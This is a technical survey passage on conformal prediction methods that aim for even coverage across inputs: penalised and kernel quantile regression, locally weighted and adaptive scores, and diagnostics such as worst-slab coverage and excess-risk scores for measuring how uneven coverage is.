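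### Too many features, and a penalty to control them

A user who can't name the relevant groups can't get around the problem by including as many features as possible. Once there are n + 1 linearly independent features, the regression can pass through all n + 1 scores exactly. The fitted threshold then equals the trial score, whatever that score is, so the method accepts every candidate answer and the guarantee holds trivially.

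Smaller numbers of useless features also make the intervals worse. Gibbs and colleagues simulated answers unrelated to the inputs, so a constant interval was ideal, and then added more and more input features to the regression. Average coverage stayed on target, but the intervals grew longer. For a given calibration set, the worst coverage error over the features also increased, though less than with plain quantile regression.

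For richer classes, the method adds a penalty that keeps the threshold function smooth. The threshold becomes g(x) = Φ(x)ᵀβ + h(x), where Φ(x)ᵀβ is a linear combination of the d chosen features, as before. The second part, h, is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions such as K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which peaks at x = x′. The class of all such functions is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, whose norm ‖h‖ measures how large and wiggly h is. The regression now minimises the average pinball loss plus λ‖h‖².

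The penalty adds a term to the first-order condition, and this term appears directly in the coverage. For a reweighting f with a part f_K in the kernel class, coverage is

1 − α − 2λ · E[⟨ĥ, f_K⟩] / E[f(X)],

plus a small error from scores that lie exactly on the threshold. Here ĥ is the fitted kernel part and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product of the space. If f uses only the chosen features, f_K is zero and coverage is almost exactly 1 − α. For other reweightings, coverage can miss the target, but the user can estimate by how much from the regression itself.

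The formula has a simple reading when f is one bump, centred at a point x. The inner product of ĥ with this bump is just ĥ(x), so the estimated coverage around x is

1 − α − 2λĥ(x) / (average weight that the bump gives to the calibration inputs).

Coverage is therefore too low where the kernel part has raised the threshold and too high where it has lowered it. The penalty pulls ĥ towards zero, so each correction is too small. For example, if λ = 0.01, ĥ(x) = 1 and the average weight is 0.2, the shortfall is 0.1, and coverage around x is 80% instead of the nominal 90%. The error tends to be larger where data are scarce, because the average weight there is small.

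This estimate is valid only under regularity conditions on the data, which the guarantee for the chosen features does not depend on. It also applies to a neighbourhood, which may be wide.

### Results on real data

Gibbs and colleagues used the penalised version to predict violent crime rates in US communities. In each of 200 random splits, they calibrated on 650 communities and tested on 694, with a 90% coverage target. The chosen features were an intercept and the percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents, and the kernel part used all the inputs, including age and income.

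The method reached the target coverage on average and also when communities were weighted in proportion to any one of the four percentages. Split conformal prediction reached it only on average. The method also improved coverage in communities where the share of a racial group was in the top half, top 30% or top 10%, although the features did not include indicators for these communities.

For the remaining inputs, the formula predicted coverage below 90% around communities with many older residents and above 90% around those with high incomes. Gibbs and colleagues compared the predictions with actual coverage at two points and found close agreement. However, the neighbourhoods were broad. The weights at each point were equivalent to counting about 275 of the 694 test communities equally, so accuracy at this scale is weak evidence about coverage for one particular community. Gibbs and colleagues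 also chose λ by cross-validation on the calibration set, which the theory does not allow, but saw no harm to coverage.

A second experiment concerned groups that are unknown at test time. The task was to identify from a microscope image which of 1339 genetic treatments a cell had received. The images came from 51 laboratory experiments on four cell types, and small differences between experiments affect how well the model predicts. Because the experiment that produced a new image is unknown, Gibbs and colleagues trained a classifier to predict it from the image and used the predicted probabilities as features. Coverage was then close to 90% for every experiment and cell type tested, while it varied widely with split conformal prediction. Results were nearly identical when the features were instead the main directions of variation in the neural network's internal representation.

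### Computing the penalised version

With a few dozen features, the method of Gibbs and colleagues is fast enough for most uses. The kernel version is much slower because it runs a binary search for every test input and fits a new kernel regression for every trial score in that search.

Liu, Jung and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this work in *SpeedCP*. They proved that as the trial score increases, the fitted coefficients change linearly, and their slopes change only when an example reaches or leaves the fitted threshold. The algorithm moves from one such event to the next until it finds the largest acceptable score. Between events, it only has to solve for the few examples that lie on the threshold. A similar path in λ lets the user examine all values of the penalty with little more computation than one fit.

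The experiments tested the algorithm on three collections of molecules, using a neural network's predictions of a chemical property. The network describes each molecule with 64 numbers, which were reduced to three before the kernel was applied, because distances in many dimensions distinguish poorly between near and far. The coverage target therefore applies to molecules with similar three-number summaries, which may differ in other respects.

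| Molecules | Time, Gibbs and colleagues | Time, SpeedCP | Interval length, Gibbs and colleagues | Interval length, SpeedCP | Interval length, one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 1531 s | 31 s | 1.92 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| QM7b | 1890 s | 33 s | 1.45 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ESOL | 625 s | 15 s | 2.68 | 1.79 | 1.80 |

SpeedCP was 40 to 57 times faster than the older program, and its intervals were at least a third shorter. Both programs solve the same kind of regression, so a difference in guarantees does not explain the shorter intervals. In a separate simulation, Liu and colleagues attribute the older program's longer intervals to its general-purpose solver, which returned overly cautious approximate solutions. SpeedCP also tunes the width of the bumps, while the older program keeps it fixed. SpeedCP's intervals were about the same length as those from a single threshold or shorter, and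 their coverage was more even across regions of the three-number summary, though a single threshold takes less than a hundredth of a second to compute.

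## Local weights and adaptive scores

The regression methods above need features or a kernel class that describe where the model does badly. Two more direct methods adapt the size of the prediction set to the difficulty of the input. The first keeps the score and computes the threshold from calibration examples close to the test input. The second keeps a single threshold and changes the score so that intervals are wide for difficult inputs and narrow for easy ones.

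### Calibrating within small cells

Lei and Wasserman divide the input space into cells of limited diameter and ask for coverage of at least 1 − α within each cell, under every distribution. They call this property local validity. A single cell containing all inputs gives marginal coverage, and as the cells shrink, the requirement approaches conditional coverage.

1. Cut the input space into cubes with sides of length w.
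2. For a new input and a candidate answer y, collect the answers of the calibration examples in the same cube and add y to them. Estimate the density of these answers, which is high where many of them lie close together.
3. Include y if at least a fraction α of the answers, counting y itself, have an estimated density no higher than that of y.

This method is Mondrian calibration that treats each cube as a category and low density as a sign of a bad fit. The rank argument therefore gives at least 1 − α coverage in each cube, at any sample size. Because the score is a density, the prediction set can consist of separate pieces. Lei and Wasserman simulated data in which many inputs have answers clustered around two values. With 1000 examples, ten cubes and a 90% target, the local sets had the desired coverage at all inputs. Sets based on one ranking of all examples covered too often at small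 inputs and too rarely at large ones.

Coverage at a single input holds only in the limit, and it requires the earlier smoothness assumptions and cells that shrink at a suitable rate. The sets then approach the ideal ones as fast as Lei and Wasserman's lower bound allows. To choose the cell width w, Lei and Wasserman split the data in half, find the width that gives the smallest sets on one half, and compute the final sets from the other. The choice is independent of the calibration data, so the guarantee within cells still holds.

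### Weighting examples by distance

Thresholds based on cells jump at the cell boundaries, and the threshold for an input near a boundary doesn't use examples just across it. *Localized Conformal Prediction* (Guan, 2021) centres the neighbourhood on the test input instead. A function H(x, x′), called the localizer, measures how close two inputs are. A common choice is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2h²)), where the bandwidth h controls how quickly H falls with distance.

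1. Give each calibration example the weight H(x, Xᵢ) and the test input the weight H(x, x) = 1. Divide all n + 1 weights by their sum.
2. Go through the calibration scores from the smallest upwards, adding up their weights. The threshold is the score at which the sum reaches 1 − α. If it never does, the threshold is infinite.
3. Output every candidate answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

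Equal weights give ordinary split conformal prediction. Guan shows that unequal weights can make even marginal coverage arbitrarily low. Suppose that 31% of patients form a central group for which the model is always exactly right, and the other 69% belong to 20 equally large outlying groups with random errors. The localizer is 1 up to a certain distance and 0 beyond it. Each outlying group is within this distance of the central group but not of any other outlying group. Nine tenths of the patients near an outlying patient then belong to the central group and have a score of zero. At a 90% target, the threshold for outlying patients is practically zero, so their prediction sets almost always miss the true value and overall coverage is about 31%.

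The weighted threshold would be correct for a patient drawn at random from the neighbourhood of x, with probabilities proportional to the weights. In this example, such a patient usually comes from the central group, but x does not.

Guan restores marginal coverage by adjusting the level 1 − α. Angelopoulos and colleagues present the corrected method in a form that makes its guarantee easy to see.

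1. For a candidate answer y, give the test input the trial score s(x, y).
2. For each of the n + 1 examples, compute a local rank. This is the share of the weight around that example that belongs to examples with lower scores.
3. Include y if the test example's local rank is no higher than the k-th smallest of the n + 1 local ranks, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉.

The local rank is itself a conformity score, and the method computes it in the same way for all n + 1 examples, so marginal coverage is at least 1 − α if the examples are exchangeable. Guan also found a shortcut that avoids a separate calculation for each candidate answer.

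In the example with outlying groups, the correction raises the level from 90% to 98.55%. Coverage becomes 85.5% in the outlying groups and 100% in the central one. This restores the average to 90% but leaves coverage somewhat uneven. Without further assumptions, the method guarantees only marginal coverage.

### Randomizing the centre

Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, obtain a stronger guarantee by centring the weights on a random point near the test input. Their localizer must be a probability density in its second argument, such as a Gaussian centred at x or a uniform distribution on the ball of radius h around x.

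1. Draw a random centre x̃ from the density H(x, ·).
2. Give each calibration example the weight H(Xᵢ, x̃) and the test input the weight H(x, x̃). Divide by the sum.
3. Compute the threshold and the prediction set from these weights as in the simplest version.

The proof fixes the centre x̃ and asks which test inputs could have produced it. Inputs close to x̃ are more likely to have done so, and given x̃, the test input follows the original distribution reweighted by H(·, x̃). Now take all n + 1 examples without their order. Each is the test example with probability proportional to its weight, so the test score exceeds the weighted threshold with probability at most α. For independent draws from any distribution, this gives

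P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | x̃) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds conditional on the random centre x̃, and averaging over x̃ gives marginal coverage. Conditioning on x̃ is similar but not equivalent to conditioning on the test input.

Hore and Barber also show that, with the uniform localizer, coverage within any set B of inputs is at least 1 − α minus the share of B's inputs that lie within 2h of its boundary. For an input further inside B, every input that could have produced the same centre is also in B, so the guarantee carries over. The bound allows for a miss at every input near the boundary, so actual coverage may be much higher.

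Suppose patients' ages are spread evenly over 80 years, the target coverage is 90%, and a hospital wants coverage in every five-year age band. With h equal to one month, four of the 60 months in a band lie near its ends, so coverage in the band is at least 83.3%. With h equal to one week, it is at least about 88.5%. But the weights then select patients from an age range of only two weeks, and the hospital needs about 19,000 calibration patients to have nine in that range on average.

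Randomization has a practical drawback too. Two runs on the same patient generally give different prediction sets.

### Choosing the bandwidth

All these methods need enough calibration examples near the test input. In the simplest weighted version, the threshold is finite only if the calibration weights, before normalization, add up to at least 1/α − 1. For a 90% coverage target, they must add up to at least 9, which is equivalent to having nine calibration examples exactly at the test input.

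The earlier example of quiet and noisy inputs shows the trade-off. Suppose 1000 calibration inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with quiet inputs below 0.5 and noisy ones above. The test input is 0.6, the target coverage is 90%, and all calibration examples within distance h of the test input get equal weight.

| Distance h | Expected examples in the window | Average coverage at 0.6 | Standard deviation over calibration sets |
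|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 4 | nearly 100%, because 98% of thresholds are infinite | – |
| 0.01 | 20 | 92% | 6 points |
| 0.05 | 100 | 90% | 3 points |
| 0.3 | 600 | 85% | 2 points |
| 1 | 1000 | 80% | 2 points |

The narrowest window rarely contains nine examples. The window with h = 0.3 includes low-noise inputs from the other side of 0.5, which lower the threshold. At h = 1 the threshold equals the pooled threshold. The best h depends on how far the test input is from where the noise changes, which the user doesn't know.

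Guan found the same pattern in a simulation with 1000 calibration examples, a 95% target and noise that grows with the input's distance from zero. With the corrected level, average coverage stayed at 94–95% for every bandwidth. The share of infinite intervals fell from 29% at the smallest bandwidth to zero at the largest, where the average length was 4.21, close to the 4.26 of a single threshold. For inputs with finite intervals at every bandwidth, the average length rose from 1.88 at the smallest to 4.19 at the largest. When the noise was constant, the bandwidth made almost no difference to the finite intervals, but 14% of all intervals were still infinite at the smallest bandwidth.

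Infinite intervals mostly occur at unusual inputs with few calibration examples nearby. Guan leaves open whether this is a fault, since an infinite interval also shows that the data contain little information about the input. Guan's automatic method uses the training data to choose a bandwidth that keeps intervals short and stable while limiting the share of infinite ones. In the simulation with growing noise, this method gave an average length of 3.15, with 1% of intervals infinite.

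### Inputs with many features

Neighbourhoods stop being local when inputs have many features. If inputs are spread evenly over a cube, a smaller cube containing 1% of them spans 1% of the range when there is one feature, 63% of each feature's range when there are ten, and 95% when there are 100. Cells have the same problem, because the number of cells multiplies with each added feature, as it does when groups are crossed. Lei and Wasserman state that their method is unsuitable for high-dimensional regression.

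The bound of Hore and Barber also weakens. For a ball of radius r with evenly spread inputs and d features, the possible loss of coverage is

1 − (1 − 2h/r)ᵈ.

If h is a twentieth of r, the loss is 10 percentage points with one feature, 19 with two and 65 with ten. A smaller h reduces the loss but leaves fewer examples in the window. Suppose there are two features and the ball contains a tenth of all inputs. To limit the loss to one point, h has to be about r/400, and it takes about 14 million calibration examples to have an average of nine within distance h of a centre inside the ball.

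A better measure of distance can help, because two patients may differ in many ways that are unrelated to how predictable their outcomes are. Guan estimates the typical size of the score at each input and builds a distance from three parts: the difference between these estimates, the distance along directions in which the estimate changes most, and the distance along the remaining directions. If the estimates are good, the relevant neighbours are inputs of similar difficulty, which are much more common than inputs that agree on every feature. But the method then depends on an estimate of difficulty, much as adaptive scores do.

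### Scores that adapt to the input

The second approach learns from the training data how the errors vary and builds this into the score. Calibration is the same as in ordinary split conformal prediction. Three constructions are common.

The first is the normalized score of Papadopoulos and colleagues, |y − f(x)|/σ̂(x), where σ̂(x) estimates the size of the error at x. The interval is f(x) ± qσ̂(x).

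Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano and others introduced in 2019, does not start from a prediction of the mean. On the training data, the user fits a lower curve l(x) and an upper curve u(x), which are meant to be the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the answer at each input. The score is

s(x, y) = max{l(x) − y, y − u(x)}.

The score is the distance from y to the nearer of the fitted curves l and u, with a negative sign if y lies between them. The interval runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q. If the curves are too close together on average, q is positive and calibration widens every interval by the same amount. If they are too far apart, q is negative and every interval shrinks.

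The third construction estimates the full distribution of a basic score at each input x. A candidate's new score is the estimated probability that the basic score at x is at most the candidate's basic score. If the basic score has a continuous distribution and the estimate is perfect, this probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at every input.

In that ideal case, the score of the true answer has the same distribution at every input. The rank argument therefore still holds when the test input is fixed, and a single threshold gives at least 1 − α coverage at every input, even in small samples. Normalized scores achieve this if σ̂ is correct and the errors differ between inputs only in scale. With perfect quantile curves, the score is at most zero with probability 1 − α at every input, but the rest of its distribution can vary between inputs. The threshold approaches zero as the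 calibration set grows, so coverage at a single input is exact only in the limit.

None of this follows from conformal calibration itself, which guarantees marginal coverage for any score. Suppose that in the example with equal halves, the estimated standard deviation is correct for quiet inputs but 1.5 instead of 3 for noisy ones. The calibrated threshold is then about 2.61. Coverage is 99% for quiet inputs and 81% for noisy ones, compared with 80% for noisy inputs with plain residuals. The score shortens the intervals for quiet inputs by a third, which reduces the average length, but it barely improves coverage for the patients who needed wider intervals.

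A correct σ̂ may not be enough to equalize coverage either. Suppose half of the inputs have Gaussian errors and half have Laplace errors, which are more often extreme, and the score divides each error by its true standard deviation. At a 90% target, coverage is nearly equal in the two halves because the two distributions have nearly the same 90% interval after scaling. At a 99% target, the miss rate is about 0.4% for the Gaussian half and 1.6% for the Laplace half.

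Bad estimates can also make the intervals very long. On two data sets of Facebook page activity, Guan found average lengths above 100 with normalized scores and about 1.1 with plain residuals. A few inputs caused the high averages. Among inputs for which all of Guan's methods gave finite intervals, the average length with normalized scores was below 1.

Local weights and adaptive scores can be combined. In one of Guan's simulations, the noise changes abruptly near both ends of the input range, and a neural network fitted to 2000 examples estimated the quantile curves poorly there. Weighting the resulting scores by distance corrected some of the unevenness. On Guan's four real data sets, adding local weights to conformalized quantile regression changed the average interval length by no more than 0.01, probably because the quantile curves already accounted for most of the variation that the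 weights could adjust for.

### Assumptions that give coverage at one input

No useful method can guarantee coverage at every input without assumptions, so any result for a single input has to restrict the distribution. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* does so for both local weights and adaptive scores. It bounds the difference between coverage at x and 1 − α by the sum of three errors, up to a constant.

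- The score estimation error is the difference between the learned score and the score that unlimited data would produce.
- The calibration error comes from computing the threshold from a finite number of examples, and it grows when the weights concentrate on a few of them.
- The mismatch error is the difference between the correct threshold at x and the one that the method would use with a perfectly learned score and unlimited calibration data.

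Using a single threshold on plain residuals leaves a mismatch error that never disappears, as in the example with quiet and noisy halves. Local weights reduce this error by using nearby examples, and adaptive scores reduce it by making the correct threshold the same everywhere.

The theorem assumes independent draws and a learned score that converges to a fixed limit as the data grow. Replacing one example must change the learned score only slightly. The limiting score must be bounded, with no gaps in its overall distribution and no jumps in its distribution at a given input. For local weights to work, the correct threshold must also change gradually between neighbouring inputs. The table compares what holds with and without these assumptions, for d features and ignoring logarithmic factors.

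| Method | Guarantee for any distribution | Order of the error at one input, under the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Local weights with corrected level | marginal coverage | 1/√(nhᵈ) + h |
| Local weights with random centre | marginal coverage, also with the centre fixed | 1/√(nhᵈ) + h |
| Quantile regression or estimated distribution | marginal coverage | error of the learned score + 1/√n |

For local weights, nhᵈ is roughly the number of calibration examples in the neighbourhood. The two terms balance when h is about n^(−1/(d+2)), and the error is then of the same order. Halving the error takes eight times as much data with one feature and about 4000 times as much with ten. Adaptive scores have no such term in the calibration step, but the score has to be accurate, and an accurate score can be just as hard to learn. Adaptive scores do better if the model can use structure in the data, for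 example if only a few features affect the noise.

If a method has conditional coverage, the input contains no information about whether the prediction set will miss the true answer. A user choosing among several scores can therefore prefer the one whose misses are hardest to predict from the input. The proposed procedure makes this choice using the calibration data, and it keeps the marginal guarantee because it treats the test input, paired with a candidate answer, the same way as the calibration examples. It must repeat the choice for every candidate answer, although a faster approximation exists.

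Bugni, Canay and Kim (2026) give a simpler method with a more direct result for a single input x in *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics*. They use only the k calibration examples closest to x, and score each neighbour's answer as if it had occurred at x, for instance with |Yᵢ − f(x)|. The threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(k + 1)⌉-th smallest score. This rank cannot exceed k, so k must be at least nine for a 90% target.

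Let r be the distance from x to the next neighbour after these k. Given r, the k answers are independent draws from the distribution of answers within distance r of x. If the test answer came from that distribution too, coverage would be at least 1 − α by the rank argument. But it comes from the distribution at x itself, so coverage can fall below 1 − α by at most the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event.

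Bugni and colleagues assume that the density of the inputs is positive at x and changes at a bounded rate nearby, and that the distribution of answers changes smoothly at x. The loss is then at most of order r, which gives

coverage at x ≥ 1 − α − C · (k/n)^(1/d)

for some constant C. The result holds for any fixed score, however inaccurate the model, and even if x lies at the edge of the input range. It doesn't require k to grow, because the coverage is an average over calibration sets. But with nine neighbours and a 90% target, coverage typically varies by about 9 percentage points from one calibration set to another, so a user who calibrates once needs more neighbours. Unlike the methods in the table, this one has no correction that would protect marginal coverage if the assumptions fail.

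With nine neighbours and a million calibration examples, (k/n)^(1/d) is 0.00001 for one feature, 0.003 for two, 0.1 for five and 0.3 for ten. Each value must still be multiplied by C, which depends on how quickly the distribution of answers changes near x. The constants in the unified theory depend on similar unknown properties. A user therefore can't calculate the coverage for a particular input from either bound, and has to look for uneven coverage in held-out data.

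## Measuring how uneven coverage is

To look for uneven coverage, a user applies a calibrated method to m labelled test examples that played no part in training or calibration. Each example gives a hit (Z = 1) if the prediction set contains the true answer and a miss (Z = 0) if it does not. The calibration set stays fixed, so the quantity of interest is

p(x) = P(Z = 1 | X = x),

the coverage at x of the sets the user will actually deploy. The average of the m hits and misses is a good estimate of coverage over all inputs. But most inputs occur only once in the test data, and a single hit is compatible with almost any value of p(x).

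More test data do not solve this problem. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) studied confidence intervals for the probability of a yes/no outcome, such as a hit or miss, at a new input. If no single input has positive probability, the length of a distribution-free interval cannot shrink to zero as the sample grows. For example, if coverage is exactly 90% at every input, Barber's formula implies that a 95% confidence interval for the coverage at a new input has an average length of at least 0.75, for any m. The hits and misses would look the same if coverage were 100% at nine tenths of the inputs and zero at the rest, scattered without any pattern. Repeated inputs would help, but Lee and Barber show that their limits on intervals for a mean answer also apply to yes/no outcomes.

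Test data can therefore reveal uneven coverage but cannot rule it out. The available measures all average hits over many inputs and differ in how those inputs are selected.

### Coverage by group

The simplest approach is to divide the test examples into groups and compute the share of hits C_g in each group g. Users then report either the lowest C_g or the coverage gap,

CovGap = average over groups of |C_g − (1 − α)|.

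Ding and colleagues used this gap with image classes as groups. When there are no natural groups, researchers often cluster the inputs with the k-means algorithm.

The gap is positive even if coverage is perfect. In a group of 100 examples with true coverage of 90%, the share of hits differs from 90% by about 2.4 percentage points on average. *Colorful Pinball* (2025), which proposes a conformal method and tests it with this measure, describes a trade-off in choosing the number of clusters. More clusters give a finer picture, but each cluster then has fewer examples and a noisier estimate. Clusters can also hide differences in coverage between easy and difficult inputs, because every C_g is close to 90% if every cluster contains the usual mix of both.

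Grouping inputs by the size of their prediction sets avoids having to choose features, but it can't detect uneven coverage when all sets have the same size. In the example with quiet and noisy inputs, plain residuals give every interval the same width, so there is only one group, and its 90% coverage doesn't show that coverage is lower for the noisy inputs. Measures of the correlation between set size and whether the set contains the true value have the same weakness.

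Grouping by the true answer can make coverage look uneven across inputs when it is even. If the answer has a standard Gaussian distribution at every input, the interval from −1.64 to 1.64 has 90% coverage everywhere. But a group containing only answers outside that interval has 0% coverage.

### Worst-slab coverage

Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020), in *Knowing what you know*, proposed searching for the groups with the worst coverage. A slab is a band of inputs between two parallel planes, {x : a ≤ v·x ≤ b}, where v is a direction in the space of features. Worst-slab coverage is

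WSC = lowest share of hits in any slab that contains at least a fraction δ of the test examples.

In practice, the search covers about 1000 random directions, with δ set to 0.1 or 0.2.

If the same data serve to choose the slab and to measure its coverage, the result is too low. Suppose coverage is exactly 90% everywhere and there are 1500 test examples. The worst of ten separate bands of 150 examples would then have about 86% coverage on average, purely by chance. A search over 1000 directions and all possible positions finds still lower values. Cauchois and colleagues bound the error, for all slabs at once, by a constant times

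√(min{d, ln |V|} · ln n / (δn)),

where d is the number of features, |V| the number of directions and n the number of test examples. With eight features, 1000 directions, δ = 0.1 and n = 1500, this is about 0.6 before the constant, so the bound is useless at that size.

*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) avoids the bias by choosing the slab on 25% of the test data and measuring its coverage on the other 75%. If coverage is 90% at every input, the measured coverage will then average 90% whichever slab the search picks. *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction with Approximate Conditional Validity* (2024) uses the same split.

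However, the split makes real failures harder to find. A quarter of 1500 examples is 375, so the smallest slabs in the search contain about 38 examples, and their coverage varies by about 5 percentage points by chance. The search will often pick a slab where coverage is low by chance instead of one with a real failure. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, found that the split version was frequently very close to the target and could mask local failures, so they mainly used the biased version. The biased values are useful for comparing methods on the same data but not as estimates of coverage.

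The result also depends on which slabs are searched. *TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of tabular data, uses bands of one feature at a time. These bands miss the uneven coverage in the earlier example, where inputs are noisy when two yes/no attributes differ, because coverage is 90% for either value of each attribute. A diagonal slab would isolate the noisy inputs, since their two attributes, coded as 0 and 1, add up to 1. With many features, though, random directions are rarely close to the right one. If one feature out of 100 determines the noise, the best of 1000 random directions has a correlation of only about a third with that feature.

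Cauchois and colleagues measured worst-slab coverage on ImageNet with 10,000 test images, a 90% target and δ = 0.2. Their own method, which estimates a separate score quantile for each input, had coverage 3–5 points higher than a single threshold, and the method of Romano and colleagues had coverage 5–7 points higher. Both methods gave larger sets on average, partly because of a few extreme cases. The Cauchois method included all 1000 labels for about 2% of images, and the Romano method included 200 or more for about 5%.

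### Predicting hits and misses

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, turn the problem into a prediction task. They train a classifier h to predict from the input whether the prediction set will contain the true answer. If coverage is 1 − α at every input, no classifier can do better on average than the constant guess 1 − α. Any real improvement over that guess shows that coverage is uneven or off target. They call the improvement the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT). With squared error, it is

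L₂-ERT(h) = average of (1 − α − Z)² − (h(X) − Z)².

The score's expected value is E[(p(X) − (1 − α))²] − E[(p(X) − h(X))²]. The first term is the mean squared deviation of coverage from the target, and the second is the penalty for an imperfect classifier. Since the penalty is never negative, the expected score never exceeds the mean squared deviation.

The recommended version measures the mean absolute deviation instead:

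L₁-ERT(h) = average of sign(h(X) − (1 − α)) · (Z − (1 − α)).

At a 90% target, an input with predicted coverage above 90% adds 0.1 to the score if it is a hit and subtracts 0.9 if it is a miss. For an input with predicted coverage below 90%, the signs reverse. The expected score equals E|p(X) − (1 − α)| if the classifier puts every input on the correct side of 90%, and is lower otherwise. Putting inputs on the correct side is easier than predicting their exact coverage probabilities. In the example with quiet and noisy halves, a classifier that tells the halves apart would score about 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

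The classifier must be scored on examples it was not trained on, because otherwise the score can be positive even if coverage is perfect. Braun and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the test data, scores on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has been scored. The coverage gap can also be positive when coverage is perfect. If its groups are weighted by size, it equals the L₁ score of a classifier that predicts each group's share of hits and is scored on its own training data.

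The score is a lower bound only in expectation, so an estimate can exceed the true value by chance. If coverage is exactly 90%, each term has a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the average over 1500 examples has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. At that sample size, a score of 1 point could easily be due to chance, but a score of 5 points would be strong evidence of a problem.

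Braun and colleagues compared the measures on simulated data with eight features, only one of which affects the noise. One method used a single threshold, and its coverage deviated from 90% by 9.8 percentage points on average. The other used the true quantiles and had exactly 90% coverage everywhere. The table shows the results with 1500 test examples.

| Measure | Single threshold | True quantiles |
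|---|---|---|
| L₁-ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| L₂-ERT | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Coverage gap over clusters | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Lowest coverage of any cluster | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 |

Coverage within clusters differed little between the two methods because the clusters mixed inputs with different noise levels. The biased version of worst-slab coverage was far below 90% even for the perfect sets, and it was still too low with 50,000 examples. The split version of Romano and colleagues would have avoided this bias.

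The L₁ score depends on the classifier used to compute it. On eight real data sets, Braun and colleagues expressed each classifier's score as a percentage of the highest score any classifier reached on that data set. Clusters averaged 34%, the boosted-tree program LightGBM 69%, and the best neural network 73%. They recommend LightGBM as the default because it takes only 2.4 seconds per 1000 examples on an ordinary processor. Their software package, covmetrics, computes these scores and the older measures.

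Because the L₁ score is an average, it can still be small when coverage fails severely in a small group. If 1% of inputs have no coverage, they add only 0.9 points to the score. On CIFAR-100, coverage looked more even for a method that ranks each label by its own probability (an L₁ score of 0.7 points) than for one that uses cumulative probabilities (4.1 points). A version of ERT based on the logarithmic loss reversed the order. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the first method's larger number of empty prediction sets, which never cover the true label and which the logarithmic loss penalizes heavily.

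### Which methods came closest to even coverage

Braun and colleagues used ERT to compare 13 conformal methods on 12 regression data sets, with a target coverage of 90%. The value to predict is a single number in six of the data sets and has two to eight components in the others. They trained on 60% of each data set, calibrated on 10% and tested on 30%, and repeated this ten times.

The table averages their results over the six data sets with single-number answers, for seven of the methods. Length is relative to plain residuals.

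| Method | L₁-ERT, in points | Relative length |
|---|---|---|
| Residual divided by estimated error size | 2.8 | 0.99 |
| C-PCP: distance to simulated answers, adjusted for its distribution at each input | 3.7 | 1.29 |
| CP²-PCP: regions around simulated answers, enlarged separately for each input | 3.8 | 1.19 |
| DR-CP: all answers with a high enough estimated density | 4.4 | 0.90 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 5.4 | 0.97 |
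| MVCS: smallest average set size | 5.7 | 0.93 |
| Plain residuals | 7.2 | 1.00 |

The normalized score that Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2002 came closest to even coverage. Its intervals were no longer than those from plain residuals and about a tenth longer than those from DR-CP, which were the shortest in the table. Braun and colleagues conclude that more even coverage often requires larger sets. The two methods based on simulated answers did need larger sets, but the increase can be small, as it was with the normalized score.

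For answers with several components, CP²-PCP had the lowest average score, at 4.7 points, compared with 5.2 for normalized residuals and 7.0 for plain residuals. Braun and colleagues also count C-PCP among the best methods here, but its average score exceeded 11 points on two of the six data sets, where its scores varied greatly between runs. No method scored below 6 points on the two data sets with eight-component answers.

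Small differences in these tables are unreliable, because each score is a lower bound and one method's failures may be harder to predict than another's. The scores also include any deviation in overall coverage. With about 800 calibration examples, as in some of these data sets, overall coverage typically varies by 1 point.

### Choosing a method by its estimated coverage

Conformal Prediction Assessment, the framework of Zhou and colleagues, also trains a classifier on hits and misses, but it takes the predicted probabilities at face value. Its main measure is the Conditional Validity Index,

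CVI = average of |h(X) − (1 − α)|.

The index is the sum of an undercoverage part, from inputs whose predicted coverage h(X) is below the target, and an overcoverage part, from the rest. When average predicted coverage equals the target, the two parts are equal, so the share of inputs below the target is more informative than the relative sizes of the parts.

Unlike ERT, the index does not compare the classifier's predictions with held-out hits, so it is not a lower bound. It is too high if the classifier fits noise, and zero if the classifier predicts 90% everywhere. Zhou and colleagues prove that the index converges to the true mean deviation if the classifier's largest error over all inputs tends to zero. By Barber's result, no classifier can guarantee this without assumptions about the data.

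Their selection procedure, CC-Select, splits the data in half, builds each candidate method on one half and computes its index on the other. It repeats this over several random splits and picks the method with the lowest average index. In four simulated settings with 2000 examples and nine methods, the ranking was close to the true one, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.90 on a measure that gives more weight to larger differences between methods. The estimated top three included between 58% and 92% of the true top three. Logistic regression failed as the classifier in a nonlinear setting because it can only separate inputs along a flat boundary. Zhou and colleagues recommend at least 800 examples, half of them for the evaluation.

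On nine real data sets, the methods that CC-Select chose had an average worst-slab coverage of 76.5%, compared with 67.1% for plain residuals. These figures come from the biased version, so they understate actual coverage. Always using normalized residuals would have given 76.4%, so the selection procedure added almost nothing to a good default. The largest improvement was on a health expenditure data set with 139 features, where normalized residuals raised worst-slab coverage from 44% to 80% and shortened the average interval by a third. Local weights gave only 46–52% there, consistent with their difficulties in high dimensions.

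The classifier can also show where a method fails. On hourly bicycle rentals, intervals based on plain residuals had 89.6% coverage overall, but below 60% during rush hours on warm days and well above the target at night. Conformalized quantile regression removed most of this difference.

Zhou and colleagues checked the classifier by grouping inputs with similar predicted coverage and comparing the predictions with each group's actual coverage. The two usually differed by less than 1 percentage point on average. This is weak evidence that the predictions are right for individual inputs, because a classifier that predicts 90% for every input would pass this test whenever overall coverage is 90%.

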